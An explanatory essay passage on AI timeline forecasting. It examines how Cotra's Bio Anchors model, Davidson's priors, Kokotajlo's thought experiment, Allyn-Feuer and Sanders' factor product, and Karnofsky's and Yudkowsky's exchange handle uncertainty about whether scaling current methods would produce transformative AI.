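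Ord and his co-authors also apply their argument to itself. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million, a hundredfold increase. In the example with the table, 10% confidence in S moved the forecast by only four percentage points. A doubtful argument can therefore change a forecast far more, in proportion, when the forecaster would otherwise consider the event almost impossible than when they already give it a 30% chance.

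For an argument to be sound in their sense, its theories and models only have to be adequate, meaning precise enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for the orbits of electrons. Similarly, an estimate may be precise enough to identify the decade but not the year, because even a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date so little.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they expected.

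In a compute-based forecast, S is part of the theory, while the formula for training compute and the projected growth rates make up the model. Either can be wrong even if S is true, as Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was. P(S) is therefore higher than the probability that the whole argument is sound. If a forecaster gives S a probability of 0.7, and the model a probability of 0.6 of being adequate if S is true, the probability of both is 0.42, before allowing for mistakes in calculation.

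### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if certain conditions hold, while an all-things-considered forecast also accounts for the chance that they don't. "If the ferry sails, it will arrive by noon" can be a sound prediction even on a day when a storm keeps the ferry in port, but a passenger with a one o'clock appointment also needs to know about the storm. Similarly, a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive if the scaling hypothesis is true can be sound even if the hypothesis is false.

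Cotra describes her model as estimating the probability that some project could afford the compute to train transformative AI, assuming that spending, prices and algorithms progress as usual. A government limit on the size of training runs, for example, would violate that assumption without making S false. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, she writes that the model is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI".

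She expected the model's probability to be too high for 2025 and too low for 2075. Even if a project could afford the compute, a few years was little time to prepare datasets, test a system's robustness and comply with regulations. She also thought researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by 2075.

Cotra based her own view on the model by treating its output as a rough central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. She admitted that this meant combining in her head many considerations that a fully transparent analysis would handle separately. She told Filan that her distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, to allow for the chance that the model was wrong. But her overall view in 2020 was close to the model's output, so the two are easy to confuse. Quoting "50% by 2052" without the conditions presents a conditional forecast as an unconditional one.

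A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and count doubt about S twice. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that Cotra reserves some probability for the case in which all her anchors are too low. Her published probabilities therefore already include some doubt about S, and multiplying them by P(S) would count that doubt again. The two-branch formula needs the probability from the part of the model in which S is true.

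Conditional forecasts also have a weakness, because forecasters can always blame a failed condition. Someone who gave transformative AI a 90% chance by 2050 if S is true can say that S was false if it hasn't arrived by 2060. They may be right, but this defense only counts if they stated P(S) beforehand, so that others can score the whole forecast.

### Whether P(S) is too vague to use

P(S) may still belong in a calculation, even though there is no record of past cases from which to estimate it and two informed people may give values as far apart as 0.2 and 0.9.

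A forecaster who leaves out P(S), the probability that the scaling hypothesis is true, still assumes a value for it. Taking the conditional forecast as the probability of transformative AI sets P(S) to one, while discarding the estimate because S is uncertain treats P(S) as zero. The evidence supports far less certainty than either value implies.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares assessing risks from AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to support their warning. The paper argues that people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

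A vague probability can also be enough. Suppose a forecaster in the invented example will say only that P(S) is between 0.3 and 0.8. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 is then between 48% and 78% after a low estimate, and between 14% and 24% after a high one. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so the forecaster has learned something from the estimate without settling on a value for P(S).

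Astral Codex Ten calls a related mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Some critics reasoned that because Bio Anchors could be wrong, they could keep believing nothing unusual would happen. In the formula, they set P(S) to zero and then set the chance of transformative AI without S close to zero. The second step needs its own argument, because doubt about one way of building transformative AI is not evidence that every other way will fail.

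The objection still has some force against forecasters who choose P(S) carelessly. In the example, raising P(S) from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the estimate more than 20 times as informative. If a forecaster picks 0.5 only because they can't rule S out, most of the estimate's informativeness comes from a guess. The compute estimate mostly concerns how much compute would be needed if known methods work, so evidence that they do work has to come from elsewhere, such as what models can do as developers train them with more compute.

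## How forecasters put a probability on the assumption

Cotra gives a probability of about 10% that the 2020 training requirement lies beyond all six of her anchors. This is her residual weight, the probability a forecaster reserves for the requirement being larger than all of the model's estimates. It covers both a finite requirement larger than any anchor suggests and an infinite one, where the methods of 2020 would never produce transformative AI. The other 90% is her probability for the version of the scaling hypothesis that specifies a range for the compute required, which in her case ends at the top of the evolution anchor.

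An anchor counts as correct if any training run succeeds with an amount of compute typical of that anchor, however the model is trained. For example, the lifetime anchor could be correct even if no one trains a model in a way that resembles a childhood. The anchors serve here as ranges of compute, and each weight is the estimated probability that the required compute falls in that range.

### The seven weights

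Cotra first judged it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough with 2020 methods, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She then chose weights for the four anchors requiring the least compute and got the weights for the long-horizon and evolution anchors by subtraction.

| Case | Weight | Running total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
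| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | Models need many more examples than people do to learn a comparable task. |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% | Learning to predict what happens next may account for most of the training cost. |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | Researchers are unlikely to find an architecture that works like a genome soon, but the estimate may indicate how much long-horizon data a mixture of tasks needs. |
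| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | A model trained on feedback after hours or days should manage much more valuable tasks than one trained on feedback after seconds. |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% | What remains of the 80%. |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | What remains of the 90%. |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | A direct judgement. |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for short and long horizons. The medium horizon gets the most weight because Cotra expects shortcuts to help, but only to a limited extent. If learning to learn seems to need a horizon of several months, she finds it easier to believe that developers could shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six. She admits that dividing the weight among the anchors depends more on intuition, and varies more from person to person, than judging whether the evolution anchor would be enough.

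### Her reasons for 80% and 90%

Cotra treats the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" that is conservative because it assumes developers find no shortcuts for training long-horizon skills. If even this estimate were too low, she thinks the cause would probably be one or both of two problems.

**Training might not find the model.** Training can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the network worse although much better settings exist elsewhere. Some settings might make a network of the right size transformative, but there might be so many bad local minima that no technique researchers could design in a few years would find those settings.

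**The estimates might be too small.** In that case, the techniques would work, but a transformative model would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than a human brain or train on far more than ten data points per parameter.

Cotra considered both problems possible but saw no strong reason to expect either. Simple training methods had already produced many useful behaviours, including language modelling, which seems important to many transformative tasks. Models in 2020 were poor at learning new skills quickly, but they may have been too small. She estimated that they should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she did not think their observed abilities obviously contradicted this. She could understand someone giving a probability of one third, instead of 80%, that the long-horizon anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough, but not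 a probability much lower than one third.

Her first argument for the 90% is that machine learning has matched some of evolution's results with far less compute. On her figures, all animal nervous systems together performed about 3e24 FLOP per second, so AlphaStar's entire training run used as much compute as about a thirtieth of a second of evolution. If training needed as much compute as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, something like tiny jellyfish. She adds that engineers could improve on natural selection, because animal populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy measure of ability.

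Her last argument is that experts who are pessimistic about deep learning probably have in mind much smaller training runs than the evolution anchor allows. The anchor allows almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. That is enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than existing ones, on far more data than current trends imply. Most experts have never considered a training run of that size.

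The last of these arguments can't take anyone from 50% to 90%, because ignorance about enormous training runs is only a good reason not to be confident that such a run would fail. The comparison with AlphaStar is positive evidence, although StarCraft has a simulator and a clear winner, which a developer may lack for scientific research or running a company. Cotra thought a residual weight nearer 25% would be defensible. She did not see how someone would defend 50% or more, but allowed that she might be missing some arguments.

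The 90% also covers methods other than deep learning. The evolution anchor assumes that developers' search methods might be less efficient than gradient descent, so part of its 10% belongs to something closer to blind search than to scaling up a neural network. Cotra's 80% is more relevant for a forecaster who takes "the scaling hypothesis" to mean that larger neural networks trained by gradient descent would be enough.

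### Learning from the absence of transformative AI

Before weighting the anchors, Cotra lowered the probability of requirements that companies could already have met. She calls her reasoning an "efficient markets" argument. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and AI companies would have spent much more if they had expected a large profit.

The correction follows the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

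new probability of requirement x ∝ old probability of x × chance of seeing no transformative model by 2020 if x were the requirement

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Cotra sets the last factor to zero below 1e23 FLOP and to one above 1e27. Between those values, it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so it is a quarter at 1e24, a half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26. She then rescales the result so that the probabilities again add up to one.

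She says this only loosely approximates a Bayesian update, because she chose these factors by judgement rather than deriving them from a model of how companies invest. DeepMind had used 1e23 FLOP on a video game, but nobody had used that much on every promising kind of task, so the argument relies on a guess about what other companies would have tried if success had been within reach.

The correction removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other's. If an anchor loses more probability, its prediction was worse, so a full update would also reduce its weight relative to the rest. Cotra adjusted for this by judgement when she chose the weights. If we work backwards from her final figures and ignore the other anchors' small losses, the lifetime anchor would have started at 6.8% and ended at 5%, while the residual would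 have risen from 9.6% to 10%. The absence of transformative AI in 2020 was some evidence that known methods would never be enough, but very little, because almost none of the range of training compute had been affordable. A forecaster can repeat the update as training runs grow.

### What a larger residual does to the dates

The residual case also needs a probability for each date. Cotra makes the "somewhat conservative" assumption that if the requirement is above the evolution anchor, nobody will develop transformative AI this century. This sets the second branch of the two-branch formula to zero, so the forecast can never exceed 90%. On Epoch AI's figures, it reaches only about 78% by 2100, because some amounts of compute within the anchors' range remain unaffordable.

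Under this assumption, the effect of a different residual is easy to work out. Let r be the residual weight and G(t) the probability of transformative AI by year t if one of the anchors is right. The forecast is (1 − r) × G(t). With r at 10% and a forecast of 50% for 2052, G(2052) is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. If the forecaster raises r and keeps the other weights in proportion, G stays the same and every year's probability changes by the same factor:

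- With a residual of 25%, the factor is 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or 0.83. The probability for 2052 falls from 50% to about 42%. The median moves to the year in which Cotra's original curve reaches 60%.
- With a residual of 50%, the factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56. The probability for 2052 falls to about 28%, and the forecast never reaches a median, because the original curve would have to reach 90%.

The forecast's median falls after this century once the residual exceeds about 42%, since 78% × 0.58 ÷ 0.9 is about 50%. Two forecasters with residuals of 40% and 45% may therefore sound very different, because the first gives a year late in this century and the second says "not this century", even though their probabilities for any date differ by only a few points. Comparing forecasts at a fixed date is better than comparing their medians for this reason.

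The judgement about the long-horizon anchor affects the forecast much more than raising the residual to 25% does. Suppose a forecaster leaves the residual at 10% but replaces Cotra's 80% with one third, a figure she could understand, and again keeps the lower-compute anchors in proportion. The weights of the five anchors that need the least compute are then multiplied by 0.42. The probability for 2031 drops from 10% to about 4%, and the probability for 2052 from 50% to 21% or slightly more, depending on how much of the evolution anchor's range is affordable by then. Whether deep learning could "ever" work may therefore matter less to the dates than whether it could work with less than about 1e38 FLOP.

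### A fallback forecast instead of zero

A probability of zero is too low for the residual case. Even if the requirement with 2020 methods is 1e45 FLOP, better algorithms could reduce it to an achievable amount, or researchers might find an unrelated method. A forecaster can replace the zero with a forecast that doesn't rely on an estimate of the compute needed.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, treats the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a series of trials and estimates the chance of success from how long the field has tried without succeeding. Suppose the chance in the first year of research was 1 in 300. On a simple version of the rule, each year of failure adds one to the 300. The field is usually said to have begun in 1956, so after 64 years without success, the chance of success is 1 in 364 for the next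 year and about 4% over the next 16 years.

In his *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), Davidson counts trials in calendar years, researcher-years and the compute used to develop AI. The last two give higher probabilities when researcher-years and compute grow quickly. His central estimate is about 8% by 2036, and other plausible assumptions give anything from 1% to 18%. For 2100, his central estimate is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

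The forecaster uses these figures as a fallback by multiplying them by the residual and adding the result to the earlier forecast. The table starts from Cotra's probabilities of 18% by 2036, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. It uses Davidson's central estimates for 2036 and 2100, and a linear interpolation between them, 11%, for 2052.

| Residual weight | By 2036, zero / fallback | By 2052, zero / fallback | By 2100, zero / fallback |
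|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% / 19% | 50% / 51% | 78% / 80% |
| 25% | 15% / 17% | 42% / 44% | 65% / 70% |
| 50% | 10% / 14% | 28% / 33% | 43% / 53% |

With Cotra's own residual, the fallback hardly matters, so setting it to zero was a harmless simplification. With a residual of 50%, the fallback adds ten percentage points to the probability by 2100 and restores a median late in the century. The choice of fallback matters too. The top of Davidson's range, 18% by 2036, is almost as high as the 20% that Cotra's model gives for that year if one of the anchors is right, so anyone who accepted 18% would get nearly the same forecast for 2036 with any residual.

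Forecasters have reasons to use a lower fallback than Davidson's central figures. His forecast is meant to apply whether or not scaling works, so part of his 8% comes from cases where it does. If 2020 methods would not produce AI even with more compute than evolution used, AI is harder than his starting assumptions suggest and should be less likely to arrive by 2036. Counting compute as trials also brings back some of the reasoning the fallback was supposed to avoid.

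The difference in definitions has the opposite effect. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Cotra thinks a somewhat less capable system could be transformative, which would make the probability of transformative AI higher than the probability of AGI. Nobody has measured either effect, but the possible error is only a few percentage points for a residual between 10% and 25%.

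### Asking about a trillion times more compute

A weight for "none of the anchors" is hard to judge because the anchors are abstract. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; "OOMs" are orders of magnitude) uses a thought experiment to elicit nearly the same probability. In 2016, a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind and OpenAI then use 1e35 FLOP on projects that in reality used 1e23. The reader estimates the probability that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020.

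Before he answers, Kokotajlo sketches five projects that would fit the budget:

- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar scaled up to the size of a human brain. It trains on all of the roughly 30,000 games in the Steam online store, for about 1e34 FLOP, and also learns to predict text, images and video.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts from a transformer with 1e17 parameters, trained on the world's text, audio and video. People build a library of functions from it, such as breaking a question into parts or checking a fact, and combine them into large "bureaucracies" that carry out whole projects. Developers then run 50,000 of these bureaucracies at a time, copy the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.
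- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a simulated world. Cotra's estimate for this is 1e41 FLOP, so the project must be a million times more efficient than nature. It could start with large-brained land animals, for example, and reward them with food for solving puzzles.
- **Skunkworks** designs machines by generating variations, testing them in very detailed simulations and keeping the best. Kokotajlo is not sure how much this one would matter.
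- **Neuromorph** simulates a brain neuron by neuron from an imperfect scan. A simulated year costs about 1e25 FLOP, so developers could run 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains and search for a version that works.

Kokotajlo puts a 90% probability on 1e35 FLOP being enough for transformative AI. He would say 99% if he made no allowance for unknown problems or other people's judgement. Cotra's median estimate of the compute required is roughly 1e35 FLOP, which implies a probability of about 50%. She gives about 90% to the requirement falling anywhere in the range up to the evolution anchor.

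He works out how this changes the dates for a forecaster who answers 80%. If that forecaster scales up Cotra's distribution below 1e35 proportionally, every probability there is multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. Cotra's curve reaches 30% shortly after 2040, and 30% × 1.6 is 48%, so the median moves from the early 2050s to the early 2040s. An answer of 90% gives a factor of 1.8 and a slightly earlier median.

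Kokotajlo chose 1e35 because he thinks the answer is obvious if compute is unlimited. Neural networks can in theory represent almost any function, and with unlimited compute one could search for the right architecture, so he takes it for granted that some amount would be enough. He thinks the disagreement is about whether a "large but not too large" amount would be enough. People have to choose an amount before they can answer his question.

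But this question is broader than the scaling hypothesis. Crystal Nights relies on artificial evolution and Neuromorph on brain simulation, so someone could answer 90% and still doubt that a larger language model would ever be transformative. Researchers in the story also have five years to experiment on extraordinarily fast computers, and might discover better algorithms. Cotra allows a few years of work too, but on ordinary computers. A high answer therefore supports the claim that 1e35 FLOP would be enough for some method more than the claim that it would be enough for deep learning.

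The scenarios describe how developers would use the compute in much more detail than why the results would transform the economy. In the discussion below his essay, Kokotajlo accepts that he mostly described how the systems would be trained and left the conclusions to the reader. A program that plays 30,000 games superbly might be good at nothing else. To transform the economy, its skill would have to carry over to tasks that take months and have no score. Cotra tries to capture this question with horizon length.

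Shah asked why, if Neuromorph had a good chance of working for a human brain, nobody had made it work for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. He calculated that, with the same compute per neuron, running 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a simulated day each would take about 3e17 FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, since every worm has the same neurons in the same arrangement and its genes can specify each one closely. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the price to only $300. He expected the project to produce gibberish, because researchers would not know how to connect the neurons or feed in signals, and searching all the possibilities would soon use up the budget. Kokotajlo already considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, though still more likely than not.

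Shah's broader objection applies to all five projects. He argues that people rarely design things that work much better than their natural counterparts, and evolution used a great deal of compute to produce brains, so reproducing its result with current technology could plausibly take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude. Cotra's higher-compute anchors rest on the same reasoning. Kokotajlo himself later added that the scaling laws might break. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that performance would level off within the next six orders of magnitude, and thought Amp(GPT-7) and similar projects would probably fail if it did.

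Even a forecaster who accepts his 90% has to decide how to distribute it. Suppose they start with a 20% probability that the requirement is below 1e29, 30% that it is between 1e29 and 1e35, and 50% that it is higher. After the thought experiment, they move 30 points from above 1e35 to below it. If they spread these points in proportion, the probability below 1e29 rises from 20% to 32%. If they believe a requirement that low would take a lucky discovery about efficient learning, on which the five projects have no bearing, they may leave it at 20% and put all 30 points between 1e29 and 1e35. If effective compute grows fourfold a year from 1e23, it reaches 1e29 in ten years and 1e35 in twenty. The probability of meeting the requirement in the first decade is therefore 20% or 32%, depending on a choice that the thought experiment doesn't settle.

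Kokotajlo's proportional rule is reasonable for someone who has no such specific belief. It would be odd to think that 1e35 is very likely enough and 1e34 very likely isn't, when all five projects would look almost as impressive with a tenth of the budget. But this argument becomes weaker with each further order of magnitude, and 1e29 is six orders of magnitude below 1e35.

### A separate factor for inventing the algorithms

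Cotra and Kokotajlo both express doubt about current methods as a probability that a given amount of compute won't be enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, treat inventing the algorithms for AGI as a separate condition. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list ten things that must happen by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

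"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 60% chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms, a 40% chance that someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do, and a 16% chance that the cost of running it falls below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. The product of these three is 3.8%. The other factors are cheap, capable robots (60%), a massive expansion of chip and power production (46%), and avoiding serious delay from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%). The product of all ten is 0.4%.

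If the 60% probability for algorithms became 100%, the forecast would rise only from 0.4% to 0.67%. The lowest factor, running cost, depends on a compute estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs between 1e20 and 1e21 FLOP per second, which is five or six orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure. They also expect hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. Even if all three technical factors were certain, the other seven would keep the forecast at about 10%.

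They admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Ten factors of 80% each, for instance, give only 11%. They say the method would be unfair if it overlooked alternative routes to the same result, but reply that their steps are generic and don't presuppose a particular kind of algorithm. They say it would also be unfair if it used the ordinary probability of a step instead of its probability given the earlier steps, but reply that several of their figures would have been quite different without this condition. For example, they expect chip factories to be built much faster in a world on the way to AGI, and the risks of war and regulation to be higher.

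The second mistake can be large. Suppose 40% were the ordinary probability of fast learning, and fast learning were possible only if someone had already invented the algorithms. The probability of fast learning given the algorithms would then be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, and the two steps together would have a probability of 40% instead of 24%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake, but readers can't check that from the numbers alone. The mistake seems especially hard to avoid here, because a discovery that produced the algorithms for AGI could easily solve much of the learning problem too.

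Their 60% is the chance that someone will have suitable algorithms by 2043, including algorithms nobody had thought of in 2023. Cotra's 90% concerns only the methods of 2020, so the two figures also aren't equivalent. Her forecast already accounts for slow discovery after 2020, which would mean slower algorithmic progress and later dates. Her curve passes 30% shortly after 2040. Multiplying that by 60%, to allow for the chance that the algorithms don't exist yet, would give 18%, but most of the reduction would double-count a doubt already included in her compute requirement and dates.

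### Counting the same doubt twice

The same risk arises with data and training environments. Cotra's residual assumes that developers have both, so a shortage of either is not a reason to raise the residual. She allows for such shortages when she widens the final forecast. She told Filan that this uncertainty from outside the model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it.

A forecaster might doubt that anyone can build good training environments for projects that last several months. They might then move weight from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one, since developers would get no useful feedback until the end of a project. They might raise the residual to 25%, because models that can't practise long projects may never learn to do them. They might also multiply the forecast by 0.7, for the chance that the environments exist in time. The last two steps alone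 reduce the probability for 2052 from 50% to 42% and then to 29%. If all three steps account for the same doubt, the forecaster should take only one of them.

Separate penalties for methods and data are correct when the two problems are independent. Suppose the methods have a 75% chance of being good enough and the data a 70% chance of being available. The chance of both is 53% if the two are independent, but it can be as high as 70% if they share a cause. They could well share one, because a model that needs an enormous amount of experience to learn anything makes the methods look inadequate and the data look scarce. A discovery that made learning more efficient would then remove both problems.

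Wars, pandemics and depressions are also easy to count twice. A user of Cotra's spreadsheet can allow for them by putting more weight on the anchors that require more compute, which makes the forecast dates later. Multiplying the result by the corresponding factors from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, which together come to about 60%, would then count the same disasters again. It is clearer to leave such events out of the training requirement, since a war can delay a training run without changing how much compute the run needs.

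## Whether the estimate still sets an upper limit if AI is built another way

Holden Karnofsky relies heavily on Bio Anchors for his view of when transformative AI will arrive, but he doubts that anyone will build it the way Bio Anchors describes. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he expects a more gradual process, with no single "master run" that teaches one model the hardest tasks by trial and error. Narrow systems such as voice recognition and translation would prove useful, which would attract money and give companies data on how people work with AI. The systems would then take over broader parts of each task, partly because they get bigger and partly because people find better ways to design and train them. Eventually some combination of AIs would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative.

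He contrasts Bio Anchors with climate models. As he understands them, climate modellers make a best guess about each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, then combine the guesses into a prediction. Bio Anchors leaves out factors that people can already identify and that will almost certainly matter. He therefore uses it to judge how surprised he should be if transformative AI has not arrived by a given date, and doesn't treat its median as the most likely year.

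### The argument in four premises

Cotra gives the reasoning behind this use in a passage on what happens if transformative AI comes by a different path, which Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She applies it to a transition driven by many separate technologies, and also to an AI paradigm that owes nothing to modern machine learning. The argument has four premises:

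1. A known route would work: developers could train a transformative model with current methods and an amount of compute X.
2. Developers can afford X by year Y.
3. The other things this route needs, such as data, training environments and researchers, exist by year Y.
4. Once the known route is open, somebody takes it, unless somebody has already taken a cheaper one.

Transformative AI will therefore probably arrive by year Y. None of the premises is a prediction about which method developers will use, so the argument doesn't depend on the route version of the scaling hypothesis.

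Let T be the date of transformative AI, K the date when the known route opens, and A the date when the first alternative does. If developers use whichever comes first, then

T = min(K, A) ≤ K

A new discovery can bring transformative AI forward but can't delay it past K, the date when all the inputs for the known route are available. If K is 2055 and somebody finds a cheaper method in 2040, then T, the date transformative AI arrives, is 2040. If the cheaper method would not have come until 2090, T is 2055. K itself depends on whichever input arrives last. If compute is affordable in 2045 but suitable training environments don't exist until 2060, K is 2060. A compute-based forecast estimates only the date for compute, which is 2045 in this example.

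Nobody is certain of the premises, so the argument sets a lower limit on the probability of transformative AI by year Y. That limit is the probability that all four premises hold for that year. Suppose a forecaster gives them probabilities of 80%, 90%, 80% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The product is 52%. If another method has a 20% chance of succeeding when at least one premise fails, the forecast rises to 61%. If the forecaster then becomes convinced that no other method will succeed, the forecast falls only to 52%.

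Cotra recognises that, on this reasoning, her probabilities should be too low, because they describe only one of many paths. Some of her technical advisers do consider them low, but she is unsure, because other distortions push her estimates up. Raising the forecast to account for other paths also risks counting some of them twice. An anchor counts as correct whichever method succeeds with that much compute, so her forecast already includes some of the alternatives, and a forecaster should raise it only for methods that the anchors don't cover.

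Karnofsky's 2021 figures show how soft he thinks the limit is. He also gives the range of answers he could sympathise with.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% | 40–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third | 80–90% |

He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would usually translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he gives a lower one here because he thinks people who predict something so unusual carry a burden of proof. He still sees a one in three chance that it will not have arrived by 2100.

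### The known route has to work

If current methods would never produce transformative AI, K is infinite, so T ≤ K still holds but puts no limit on T. The first premise is therefore the scaling hypothesis with a specified amount of compute.

If AI is built another way, the estimate still sets an upper limit on when it arrives, but only if large neural networks would also have worked. Suppose two critics both expect AI to come from a method that nobody has invented yet. One thinks that large neural networks would also get there, though only with an enormous 1e38 FLOP, and the other thinks that they would level off first. If 1e38 FLOP becomes affordable in 2060 and the other premises hold, the first critic should expect transformative AI by about 2060, whatever the new method turns out to be. The second critic has no reason to expect it by then.

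Cotra accepts that she needs this premise. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), a review of criticisms, quotes her view that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying if they had 2020 methods, as much training data as they wanted, and an amount of compute somewhere between her lifetime and evolution anchors. She adds that her model would not be useful to anyone who thought this improbable.

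### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, criticises Bio Anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Some of his objections apply only to Cotra's median, while others also apply to the upper limit.

Yudkowsky begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, based on when a supercomputer would be as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky argues that even if Moravec had the biology right, he didn't know that future researchers would be able to turn that much compute into a mind. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy replies that Moravec obviously forgot to include the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky answers that this seems obvious only to people who have never known any AI technique except deep learning.

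In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defends the forecast Moravec made in 1988 for the 2010s. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and by that standard the forecast looks much better than the conventional view that nothing of the kind was coming. He argues that Yudkowsky, who seems to expect it earlier, should be even more impressed. This is a fair defence of the forecast as an estimate, which can be a few decades early and still be informative. An upper limit fails if the date passes without the event, so the defence doesn't cover that use of the forecast. Moravec's date would have failed as a limit because, contrary to his first premise, a brain's worth of compute was not enough with any method people knew.

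Yudkowsky also mentions a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that AI forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of 2050, fits the rule exactly, and he suspects that its adjustable inputs led her to a number people find psychologically comfortable. Karnofsky thinks past forecasts fit the rule poorly. A line that a commenter fitted to them gave more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020, although the fit to Platt's rule looked better once the commenter left out predictions for dates after 2100. Karnofsky also notes that his own median was 40 years away, while several people who had worked through the same analysis had medians of 15 years or less. People can therefore use the model and reach answers other than thirty years, but these differences also show how much it depends on judgement.

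The next objection, which Yudkowsky makes, is that people who invent AI programs will use computation so differently from the way evolution used it that comparing the amounts is pointless. He expects Cotra's estimates to fail for the same reason. The first successful design may not even have the properties she estimates, for instance because an important component isn't a neural network. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply describes evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs, and thinks anyone who wants to predict the length of one path from the other has to show that the two are connected.

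Karnofsky answers that a large difference between two processes doesn't refute the guess that one needs no more compute than the other. He thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which is enough to support an upper limit. Suppose the known method would work at 1e35 FLOP and developers find another that needs 1e28. Cotra's estimate would be ten million times too high for the method they use, and transformative AI would arrive well before the limit. If the new method needed 1e45 FLOP instead, developers could use the known method sooner. The objection therefore weakens the median a great deal, but it casts doubt on the limit only if there is also doubt that the known method works.

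Yudkowsky raises the same doubt when the character representing Open Philanthropy in the dialogue asks whether its calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. He suspects that a GPT model scaled up to human size would level off not far above GPT-3, a prediction that later models did not bear out. His objection to the first premise doesn't depend on that prediction, because performance could still level off at a higher point that falls short of transformative AI.

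As far as Karnofsky can tell, this is the only passage in the essay that addresses the upper-limit argument. He doesn't think the exact GPT architecture would produce transformative AI either, but he considers something "not too far off" a strong contender. Along with the compute, researchers would have decades to invent better methods and build training environments. He sees little basis for confidence that a new paradigm will have taken over by 2040, because deep learning had been the main source of AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade and neural networks had attracted attention throughout the field's history. Earlier AI research may have changed paradigms more often, but he thinks that was probably because it was making less progress.

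Karnofsky's reply makes the first premise more plausible by changing it. The known route now includes whatever people will invent and build over several decades, and X becomes the compute needed for a method that nobody has fully described. The reply also risks counting the same inventions twice, because Cotra's projections already assume that better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for training. Inventions that reduce the compute a method needs don't necessarily enable it to do something new, so a forecaster needs separate grounds for expecting inventions that add abilities. Karnofsky relies mostly on the length of time available, which makes his reply much stronger for 2060 than for 2036.

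### Lin's review

Yudkowsky mostly states his doubt about the architecture without a technical argument. Jennifer Lin tries to provide one in *Biological Anchors external review* (April 2022). She questions whether the architectures of the time would scale to human-level AI, and whether anyone could specify a set of architectures that includes one that would.

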